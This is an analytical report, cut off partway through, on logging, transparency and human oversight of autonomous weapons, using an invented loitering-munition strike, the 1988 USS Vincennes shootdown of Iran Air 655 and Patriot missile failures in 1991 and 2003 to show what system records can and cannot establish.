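# Logging, transparency and human oversight of autonomous weapons as they grow more complex

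## What weapons can record and what human oversight requires

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. A naval mine that explodes when a hull touches it is an old example. Newer ones carry cameras, radars and computers, which can keep a log, a time-stamped record of the system's inputs, internal states and outputs and the commands people gave it. Rifles keep no such record, and after an ordinary firefight investigators often rely on witnesses, wreckage and whatever the soldiers choose to report. A good log might therefore make an attack much easier to investigate.

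The same computers can make a weapon hard for its users to understand. This affects oversight, which is people's practical ability to understand a system, limit it, stop it and investigate what it did. People disagree about how much a log helps with oversight and how much military performance to give up for oversight.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

Governments have formally debated these weapons since 2017 in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS). It meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms such as blinding lasers. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft dated 18 December 2025, covers any integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" (engaging means applying force) without a human operator intervening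 in those tasks. Despite the word "lethal" in the name, this description applies even if the users intend only to destroy objects. It also applies if a person set the target parameters in advance.

The wording is provisional. The group produced another version in June 2026, and states ended their November talks without a firm commitment to rules, as Jamey Keaten of the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The wording is still the most useful starting point. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) adopted it in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), though they expected it to change.

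*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes how these weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radar signature. It strikes when the measurements match a "target profile", a generalized description of, for example, one type of military vehicle. This process does not require artificial intelligence. Mines work this way, as do some loitering munitions (small aircraft that circle until they find something to dive on) and the close-in systems that shoot down incoming missiles, at least in certain modes. The user does not choose, and will probably not know, which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

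The user of a remotely piloted weapon knows what it will attack. The operator may sit in another country, but a person still selects the target and fires, as the ICRC notes in a question-and-answer sheet. This remains true when the weapon has an autopilot or software that keeps it locked on a target the operator has picked. A decision-support system, by contrast, recommends targets or actions to a person, who makes the decision. The line between recommending and deciding is less clear in practice, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. An officer who approves every recommendation without reading it is only nominally making the decision.

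A weapon can be under human supervision and still count as autonomous. The US Defense Department's definition, quoted in *Meaningful human command* (2023), expressly includes weapons that operators can override, as long as the weapon can attack without further input. Writers often sort weapons by the human's role: in the loop if the weapon cannot fire without a human, on the loop if a person watches and can intervene, and out of the loop if the weapon selects and engages targets alone. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, treats on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons as differing only in degree, and gives the example of a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving in a set area. A commander switches the gun on and can also switch it off, but whether that amounts to supervision depends on whether anyone could react before the gun fires.

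### Why the law turns on foresight

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, imposes three basic duties on people who plan or launch attacks. Distinction allows them to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty of precautions requires them to do everything feasible to verify targets, to minimize civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

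These duties depend on what an attacker could expect at the time of the attack, and proportionality is the clearest example. Civilian deaths alone do not make a strike unlawful, and a reckless strike is still unlawful if nobody dies.

The user of an autonomous weapon has to judge every strike that might follow at the moment of activation, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays active, whereas a soldier with a rifle judges a target in view. For distinction, the user has to foresee what will match the target profile. According to the ICRC, a profile built on the signature of a type of military submarine is unlikely to fit a merchant ship, but a profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may well fit the trucks of fleeing civilians. For proportionality, the user has to foresee who will be near a target whose position nobody yet knows. Precautions can require cancelling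 a bad attack, which is impossible without some idea of what the weapon is about to hit.

The ICRC concludes from this that using a weapon whose output people cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing". The Geneva draft's prohibition is narrower, covering weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, although the draft elsewhere calls for states to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The difference matters because people can foresee an effect without being able to explain it. For example, a crew might know from thousands of trials how often a weapon mistakes buses for troop carriers without anyone knowing why.

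The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of complex swarms, since forecasts of their behaviour would rest on probabilities. On its own, that objection is too broad, because artillery officers also work with probabilities. The ICRC also raises a stronger objection, that enemies use jamming, spoofing and disguise, so conditions in battle no longer match those in the trials.

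### An invented attack

Transparency, traceability, auditability, explainability and predictability are easy to run together. An invented attack helps to separate them.

A battalion commander releases a loitering munition to search a six-by-four-kilometre area of farmland for thirty minutes and destroy mobile rocket launchers. In the nineteenth minute, its camera picks up a long vehicle with a folded mast. The recognition software scores the vehicle 0.91 for "launcher", above the attack threshold of 0.85. A message appears on the operator's screen, and the operator does nothing. Eleven seconds later the munition hits the vehicle, a truck for drilling water wells, and kills two people. The munition radioed its log back before impact, so the battalion has the images, score, threshold, software version, position and times, and a record that the operator pressed no key.

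Transparency is the availability of information about how a system is built, what it is doing and what it has done, whether or not anyone understands that information. The battalion has a fair amount of transparency from a technical manual, the message on the screen and the log.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct an output from the data, software version, settings and human decisions behind it. For example, engineers can load the same software version, feed it the same images and get the same score of 0.91. They can also find that an officer lowered the attack threshold from 0.95 that morning, and that the munition would have flown on under the old setting.

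Auditability is the ability of someone other than the operator to check conduct against a standard, using reliable records. A military prosecutor, for example, might want to know whether a battalion did everything feasible to verify a target. If the battalion holds the only copy of the log and could have edited it, the battalion can trace the attack, but nobody else can audit it. The log also lacks some of what the prosecutor needs, such as whether the officer who changed the threshold knew that drilling crews worked in the area. It labels the vehicle a "launcher", but somebody has to visit the wreck to find out what the vehicle really was.

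Explainability is the ability to give a person a usable and accurate reason for a system's output. Reproducing the 0.91 does not supply that reason. If the software used an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its reasoning directly, an engineer could see that a long body and a mast were enough to pass. With an opaque model, engineers would need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output. The definition requires accuracy because that method might highlight the mast in the picture even if the model had reacted to the tyre tracks beside the truck.

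Predictability is the degree to which users can foresee what a system will do in given conditions. The question here is whether the commander could have known, before release, that a drilling truck might set off the weapon. Even a perfect log of the strike does not answer this, but test results could. If trials had shown that one drilling truck in twenty scored above 0.85, the commander could have foreseen the danger without an explanation of the score.

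### Before, during and after use

Before use, people test the weapon, review its legality, train its crew and set limits on it. The box, the thirty minutes and the threshold in the invented attack were such limits. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons for legality, and the ICRC says they must review a weapon again when a software change affects how it selects or attacks targets. The Geneva draft adds realistic simulations, along with restrictions on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. *Meaningful human command* argues that decision makers should have worked with the weapon in simulations, exercises and trials before they take responsibility for what it does.

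While a weapon is in use, people can supervise it, veto its actions and shut it down. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a general framework for human oversight of AI systems, describes oversight as monitoring and intervention, and a supervisor needs to be able to do both. If the operator in the invented attack had an abort key, they had eleven seconds to notice the message, look at the picture, doubt the label and press the key. *Warfare* makes a similar point about two defensive systems, the US Navy's Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which may allow for human control but operate far faster than a person can monitor and react. According to the ICRC's 2025 paper, almost all autonomous weapons now in use have human supervisors who can intervene. Its update, ICRC (2026), warns of a trend towards looser constraints on where forces may use these weapons and against what targets.

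For oversight after a weapon is used, the Geneva draft would have states maintain effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of IHL.

A log gives an investigation direct evidence, but it improves the next round of tests, reviews and limits only if somebody reads it and learns from it. The battalion could add drilling trucks to its trials or put the threshold back to 0.95, but only after two people have died. A log is of little use during an attack. The same data may reach the operator's screen, but the operator has to take it in within eleven seconds, and storing a copy does not help with that. UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) lists the kinds of control that have become prominent in the Geneva debates: control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment of use, and interaction between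 human and machine during use. A log provides none of these controls, which all operate before or during an attack.

Oversight at one stage can partly make up for its absence at another. If nobody can supervise a weapon in flight, limits on its area, targets and running time have to provide more of the control. The ICRC wants users to be able to deactivate a weapon in time wherever that is feasible, and wants an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism where it is not. It also argues that the duty of precautions may oblige a commander to choose a different weapon if it would allow a person to intervene and so reduce civilian harm. In IHL, "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking both military and humanitarian considerations into account, so the legal assessment already includes any military disadvantage of oversight.

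### Two claims about recording and complexity

The claim that recording makes attacks by these weapons more auditable needs testing against real cases. Gerald Mako makes this claim in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), arguing that if the rules required logging or interpretable models, countries could support inquiries after an incident, and courts could assess whether the harm was foreseeable and who caused it. But logging helps people trace an output, while an interpretable model helps them explain it, and a weapon can have either without the other.

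Foreseeability depends on what people knew before an attack, and lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC argues that it begins at activation, because humans can make the necessary legal assessments only before then. If that is right, some of the most important records are the test reports, warnings and settings that the commander had at activation, and a log that starts at launch will miss many of them.

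*Warfare* makes the bolder claim that autonomous weapons may be more transparent than soldiers, since research suggests that up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines would not report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent person. But the people who keep a machine's logs still have comrades to protect, even if the machine does not. Mako also concedes in the Lieber Institute article that evidence can be nearly impossible to obtain when a system's architecture and training data are classified. Whether recording helps an audit therefore also depends on who can obtain and read the record.

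The other claim is that as weapons grow more complex, armed forces must accept either weaker oversight or worse performance. The argument is that as weapons take on harder tasks, at higher speed and in larger numbers, people understand less of what is happening in the time they have. This rests partly on the belief that complex tasks need opaque models, which may be false. Many failures may also have causes other than complexity. The operator in the invented attack had only eleven seconds, and a fully interpretable model would not have provided more time. Where oversight does require a trade-off, armed forces could make it in accuracy, time or communications.

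## The USS Vincennes in 1988: system recordings that contradicted the crew

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. But the ship's computers had tracked and recorded an aircraft climbing steadily along a civil air route. The shootdown therefore allows a fairly direct comparison between a good log and what people understood at the time.

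Most of the detail comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after its lead investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

### What Aegis automated

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a powerful radar to computers, displays and missile controls. Aegis detected aircraft and computed their position, course, speed and altitude. It gave each aircraft a track number, queried its transponder about once a minute, and exchanged tracks with other ships over a data link called Link 11. It could also apply a few labels by rule, such as marking an aircraft above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots as an assumed enemy.

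Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter, and its radar operators could not judge an aircraft's size. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in an endorsement to the Fogarty report that identifying the type of aircraft was "still a matter for human judgment".

People also made the decision to fire. An operator labelled Flight 655 "unknown, assumed enemy" soon after take-off because standing orders required that label for every track originating in Iran. To fire, several operators had to press buttons in sequence, and the captain, Will Rogers, had to turn a key. Aegis was working close to the way a decision-support system does that day, not as an autonomous weapon. One of the ship's close-in guns was in automatic mode, but with a hold on its fire.

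### The last seven minutes

Iran and Iraq were at war, and US warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. At 06:43 GMT Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on Iranian gunboats, some of which had shot at the cruiser's helicopter. The gunfight was still going on when the airliner took off at 06:47, 27 minutes late, from an airport that the Iranian military also used.

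Vincennes's radar picked up the aircraft 47 nautical miles away. The aircraft's transponder replied with code 6760 in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. The ship's identification supervisor checked a timetable of commercial flights but did not match the aircraft to Flight 655.

At 06:49 the crew began radio warnings. A minute later the supervisor saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode. Its code was 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator attached that label to the track on the large screen. The tactical information coordinator, who helped maintain the air picture, queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III.

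At 06:51 Rogers's air-warfare adviser told the task force commander that an F-14 was 28 miles away and that Vincennes would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned. The commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. In the same minute an officer stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment.

Rogers held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, partly because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. The altitude reports reaching him were correct until about 06:53:45, when the airliner was some 15 miles away. The coordinator then began reporting that it was descending, and was said to be yelling by the end. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. Two missiles left the ship about 17 seconds later and hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, as it climbed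 towards its assigned 14,000.

Fogarty's investigators set the crew's recollections beside the data from the ship's tapes:

| | What crew members recalled | What the tapes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode II code 1100, and Mode III code 6675 | Mode III code 6760 throughout, and no Mode II |
| Altitude at 15 nautical miles | 7,700 feet (an air controller) | About 11,000 feet |
| Speed in the last minute | 445 knots (the identification supervisor) | 380 to 385 knots |
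| Altitude at launch | 6,000 to 7,000 feet (the anti-air warfare coordinator) | 12,950 feet |
| Altitude trend | Descending (several operators) | Climbing until the missiles hit |

Some of the crew's memories were accurate. The same air controller correctly remembered the aircraft being at 9,000 feet at 20 miles. The crew had also broadcast the climb in their own recorded warnings, addressing an aircraft at 4,000 feet at 06:49, 7,000 feet at 06:51 and 10,000 feet at 06:52.

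### Why correct data did not reach the decision

The false F-14 code probably came from another aircraft. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the device that queried transponders had a separate range setting, which did not follow the airliner and stayed on the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The supervisor attributed the reply to the airliner. Aegis's central computers never made that match and held only the code 6760 for the airliner.

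The altitude error is harder to explain, because the correct figure was available on operators' consoles. A small readout showed the altitude of whichever aircraft an operator had selected. To see whether the aircraft was climbing, the operator had to remember one number and compare it with the next. The large screens in front of Rogers and the senior officers could not show altitude in real time. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wrote that a glance at the readout would have shown the air-warfare adviser that the aircraft was climbing. Crowe recommended putting "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen so that commanders would not have to keep switching between displays. Researchers have since studied this problem in experiments on operator displays.

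The airliner's track number also changed during the encounter. Vincennes first reported it as 4474, but the frigate USS Sides reported it as 4131, and Vincennes switched to that number. At 06:51 the British warship HMS Manchester reported a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away as 4474. After that, anyone on Vincennes who called up 4474 would get the wrong aircraft, and one operator called it up for five seconds at 06:52.

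Fogarty concluded that no track mix-up had occurred because Link 11 never gave the number 4131 to two aircraft, but that does not rule out confusion over 4474. The distant aircraft with that number was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 and 450 knots that two operators later remembered for the airliner. But its recorded altitude was 11,900 feet, and Vincennes's system had stopped tracking it by about 06:53:45, when the reports to Rogers became inaccurate. The reused number is therefore at best part of the explanation.

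Rogers had only about three minutes and forty seconds between first hearing of a possible air threat and deciding to fire, and spent much of that time watching the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, so the ship made a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other. The turn threw books and loose equipment onto the floor of the combat information centre, where the crew watched their displays. Too many people were using the internal voice circuits, and the crew had to switch between circuits when the sound degraded.

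Rogers had also reorganized the air-defence team for the Gulf. The air-warfare adviser now had to talk to the task force commander by radio as well as assess aircraft. The anti-air warfare coordinator, who would normally have provided a second check, now mostly operated a console. The Fogarty report found that the change had weakened the adviser's ability to assess the airliner independently.

The crew also expected an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the Fourth of July weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and Iranian fighters had taken off during a naval battle in April. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake. A Navy medical team brought in by Fogarty suggested that the crew had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit their belief.

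To avoid these errors, the crew needed a display that made the climb obvious, a second person with time to check, and fewer reasons to assume that the aircraft was hostile. None of the errors depended on an opaque model. Aegis gave the aircraft's altitude as a plain number, and an explanation of how the computer had arrived at it would not have helped.

On USS Sides, which was about 18 miles from Vincennes and had less elaborate equipment, two crew members thought the aircraft was a regular passenger flight. Their captain judged it no threat, noting an altitude of 11,000 feet. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Sides was not in a gunfight and the airliner was not heading for it. Still, it suggests that people could interpret the available data correctly in the time they had.

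### What the tapes could and could not establish

The Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, received Vincennes's data tapes by courier on 6 July. Analysts there copied all but a tiny fraction of the data and found its quality excellent. They could plot the airliner's course second by second and reconstruct which buttons most operators had pressed. For example, the anti-air warfare coordinator had pressed "assign" and "engage" several times shortly before launch, and each time the system had responded with a prompt to select a weapon.

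The tapes also exposed a false memory by one air controller, who recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet at a range of six miles. The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet at about that range, but 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell towards the sea. Without the tapes, investigators might well have treated the controller's account as confirmation that the aircraft had been descending towards the ship.

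The recordings were much less useful for establishing what Rogers knew. Analysts could not extract data from the display system used by Rogers, the air-warfare adviser and the tactical action officer, so they could not tell which aircraft the three had called up. The ship taped its external radio channels, but the investigators' list of taped circuits does not include internal circuits 15 and 16, on which the coordinator had called out the descent. Fogarty could only suggest that the coordinator had confused range with altitude, or had read out ranges that listeners took for altitudes. Crowe noted that the four people who believed the aircraft was descending might not have reached that belief independently.

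Better recording would have narrowed these gaps. Audio from the internal circuits would have shown what the coordinator said, and display data would have shown which numbers were on Rogers's console. Neither would have shown whether Rogers looked at the numbers or believed them. Investigators needed testimony for that, and the witnesses already knew they had killed 290 people when they gave it.

The senior officers also disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still closing on the ship, had ignored every warning, and could have attacked from 13,000 feet. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. Fogarty also considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was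 not hostile, which is hard to reconcile with Crowe's argument. The tapes cannot show what Rogers would have done with a correct report.

The case is strong evidence that logging helps investigators reconstruct events. In the Pentagon's first account, Crowe described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its air corridor. Vincennes's own report after the engagement had also described a descending F-14. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's findings contradicted each of Crowe's points. That version might have survived if investigators had only had the crew's testimony. But the people in the combat information centre had the logged data live and still shot down the airliner.

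The Vincennes was also well suited to recording. A cruiser has room for tape recorders and usually returns to port with them intact, whereas the loitering munition in the hypothetical attack had to transmit its log before it hit the truck.

### Who held the evidence and what followed

The United States held nearly all the evidence. Fogarty was a senior officer at Central Command, which was responsible for the ships involved, and Crist, who commanded it, was the first person to review the findings. The investigators asked Iran through diplomatic channels for the airliner's flight recorder and wreckage, but did not have them when they reported. Crew members on Sides and US intelligence corroborated the climb and the transponder code, but these were also American sources. The US could use the data for a careful internal investigation, but outsiders did not have an equal chance to check it.

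The public version of the report left out most of the rules of engagement and redacted the finding that Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight. The crew's warnings to the airliner had placed the ship in international waters. A later declassified version restored the finding, and ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), an account from an oral-history archive of American diplomacy, also places the ship in Iranian waters. In 1992 the Newsweek article "Sea of Lies", by the journalists John Barry and Roger Charles, accused the government of a cover-up, which Crowe denied. The rules of engagement allowed US ships to pursue attackers into territorial waters while the attackers remained an imminent threat, but outsiders could not judge whether that exception applied while the finding was secret.

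According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, Navy leaders had feared that the shootdown would discredit Aegis, but the leaked findings blamed the operators. The system's design was also partly at fault. Aegis measured the altitude correctly, but its designers had left the altitude off the screens that the captain used. Fogarty himself recommended changing those screens and making the transponder device's range setting follow the selected aircraft.

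No member of the crew faced disciplinary action. Fogarty found no negligence and concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information available. Crist had given one officer a non-punitive letter of censure, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the letter withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation, according to a copy of the report in the US Department of Defense archive. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Carlucci promised new displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

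Crowe argued that Iran bore the principal responsibility, because its gunboats had started the fighting and its authorities had let an airliner fly into it. Iran took the matter to the United Nations, and on 20 July the Security Council expressed distress at the shootdown and welcomed an investigation by the International Civil Aviation Organization. In a later settlement, the United States agreed, without admitting legal liability, to pay the victims' families 61.8 million dollars, a figure given by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents.

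## The Patriot missile system in 1991 and 2003: missing records and misunderstood automation

The tapes from the Vincennes let investigators replay the shootdown almost second by second. When the US Army used its Patriot air-defence system against Iraq less than three years later, the system had no built-in recorder. One battery failed to fire at an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers, and nobody could establish how many other missiles Patriot had stopped. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriots shot down two allied jets, killing three aircrew. Eighteen countries still operate the system, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank.

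### From radar echo to launch

The Army designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe and later modified it to hit short-range ballistic missiles such as the Scud, a Soviet design that Iraq had altered to fly further. A battery has one radar, eight launchers and a control station, where the operators sit. About six batteries form a battalion, and a battalion command post coordinates them.

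The Patriot's radar sends out pulses and picks up the reflections. If a reflection looks like a Scud missile, the computer predicts where a Scud would be at the radar's next look and marks off a small region of sky there, called the range gate. From then on, the system ignores everything outside the gate. If an object appears inside it, the system counts the object as a Scud and moves the gate to the next expected position. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, gives this account in its report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

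The computer also sorts the objects it tracks into types, such as aircraft or missiles, by comparing their flight paths and other features with stored criteria. One feature is whether the object answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The operators see each object's type as a symbol on a screen.

The next step depends on the operating mode. John Hawley, who has more than 35 years of experience with Patriot, much of it as an Army psychologist, describes the two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. Patriot is therefore an autonomous weapon with a person on the loop in automatic mode, and more like a decision-support system in semi-automatic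 mode.

Hawley thinks the two modes differ much more than their positions on a standard scale would suggest, because in the automatic mode operators can let the system run or stop it but have few other points at which they can influence what it does. On the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, the modes would be at steps five (the computer acts if the operator approves) and six (the operator has a limited time to veto).

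One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and misidentification is much more likely. In its first guidance for Patriot, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. They began using it in combat in 1991 because ballistic missiles came in too fast for people to manage each step.

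### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that it killed 28 Americans and wounded 97 people, and that no Patriot battery fired at it. Alpha Battery, which protected the nearby air base, had been running for more than 100 hours.

Patriot's computer counted the time since start-up as a whole number of tenths of a second. To place the range gate, it had to convert this count into seconds, in effect by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Cutting the number off at 24 bits made each tenth of a second about 0.000000095 seconds too short. In 100 hours the clock counted 3.6 million tenths, and the errors added up to about 0.34 seconds.

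Iraq's Scuds flew at roughly 2,000 metres per second, so a third of a second mattered a great deal. GAO calculated how far the gate would move from its proper place:

| Hours since start-up | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its size, which happened after about 20 hours. At 100 hours the shift was five times that limit, so Alpha Battery's radar was searching in the wrong place.

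The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) recounted from Army documents that the battalion's commander, Major Larry Hollars, watched on a monitor in a bunker as the Scud came within about 20 miles of the air base. Meanwhile, the battery responsible for stopping the missile could not track it.

The software was easier to understand than a modern image-recognition model, and its fault was a rounding error that a student could follow on paper. The Army had built Patriot to move often and run for a few hours at a time, but in the Gulf it left Patriot batteries running in one place for days.

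### The recorders that US commanders did not use

Portable recorders for Patriot existed in 1991, but US commanders decided not to connect them because they believed the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. The worry was reasonable with Scuds only minutes away. But Israeli commanders used recorders on their Patriots, and GAO mentions no resulting shutdowns.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot project office received data from the Israeli recordings showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of operation. Engineers confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. It reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud hit.

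The delay need not have led to any deaths, because crews could reset the clock to zero by restarting the computer, which took only 60 to 90 seconds. But they had to know that a restart was needed. The project office had data showing that the gate shifted by 20 per cent in eight hours, which implies a shift of 50 per cent in 20 hours, but it did not use them to work out a safe running time. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long that was. Officials assumed that nobody would leave a battery running long enough for it to fail.

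A log exposed the fault, but the people who could have acted on it received a warning too vague to use. US units had avoided the risk of recording data themselves and relied on data they were lucky to get from another country's crews.

GAO explained the failure without a recording from Alpha Battery. Its auditors read the relevant programs, checked individual machine instructions and redid the key calculations. This worked because the same running time always produced the same clock error, but most questions about what happens in battle cannot be answered by rereading the code.

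### How many Scuds did Patriot stop?

The Army found this out when it tried to assess Patriot's performance. In early 1992 its project manager claimed that Patriot had succeeded against about 70 per cent of the Scuds it engaged, with over 80 per cent in Saudi Arabia and over 50 per cent in Israel. In April, Davis testified to Congress for GAO that the evidence did not support those figures (*Operation Desert Storm*, 1992).

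One main source was a spreadsheet that an Army manager had compiled from telephone calls, only to keep up with events. In several cases, Patriot operators had reported destroying more warheads than there were incoming missiles. Other entries had no supporting records.

The second source was an Army laboratory's draft report, which covered only about a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia. It relied on one engineer, who spent 24 days there and reached impact sites days or weeks after the impacts, often when people had already filled in the craters and removed the debris. The draft counted a warhead as destroyed in the air unless somebody had found damage on the ground, but some units had never looked for damage. One photograph of a supposedly disabled warhead showed a fuel tank.

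People also disagreed about what success meant. The project manager counted a Scud as stopped if Patriot had knocked it off course and it landed outside the protected area. An Israeli assessment counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. Better records would not have settled this disagreement, because auditors also need a definition of success to judge the data against.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) concluded that the Patriot's success rate could not be known precisely because the Army had not collected performance data. There was strong evidence of a kill, such as a wrecked Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in only about 9 per cent of engagements. Another 16 per cent had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. There was not enough evidence to tell whether the remaining three quarters were kills or misses.

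Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went much further than the auditors and argued that Patriot had not destroyed a single warhead. Patriot had its own radar and computer, but Postol relied heavily on 140 videos shot by television crews, as GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) explains. The videos were independent of the Army. However, American television recorded 30 frames a second, and a Scud flying at 2,000 metres per second covers almost 70 metres between frames, so a video can easily miss the moment of interception.

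The argument was still going eight years after the war, when *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) compared the Army's studies with the video analysis.

The missing records probably did practical harm as well as prolonging an academic dispute. According to Hawley, anecdotal reports in 1991 described Patriot misidentifying friendly aircraft and nearly firing on them. Davis also found that crews had launched missiles at false targets, and that the project manager's assessment left out how often this happened. The Army was nevertheless very pleased with Patriot after the war, and Hawley thinks this led to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. Good data on the near misses and false targets would have given sceptics evidence against that trust.

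### The loss of the Tornado

In 2003 Patriot did well at the job the Army had given it, which was stopping ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight definite successes and one probable. But Patriots also engaged two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of fighting, over 4,000 for every Iraqi missile engaged.

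The first was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March (GMT). A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was flying straight at them. Patriot sent an IFF query and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both of the Tornado's crew.

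The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. The Army had based the criteria on missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq had. The aircraft's IFF also had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit, so the crew did not know to follow the procedure for a broken IFF.

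The battery was also still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simple form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought that these codes would have made the accident less likely, although a power failure might have disabled Mode 1 too. It also thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognize a friendly aircraft.

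The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If the crew that fired on the Tornado had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Paul Scharre writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, that the battery was operating semi-autonomously and needed human approval to fire. That approval did very little to guard against error, because the crew based it on the computer's classification.

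The evidence in this case was fairly good. British investigators had the Tornado's flight recorder, its wreckage and statements from both countries' personnel, and the US Army shared information openly. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that the US inquiry found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules. If that is right, the fault lay largely in the crew's rules, equipment and training.

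### Two accounts of the F/A-18

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The two accounts of how it happened are hard to reconcile.

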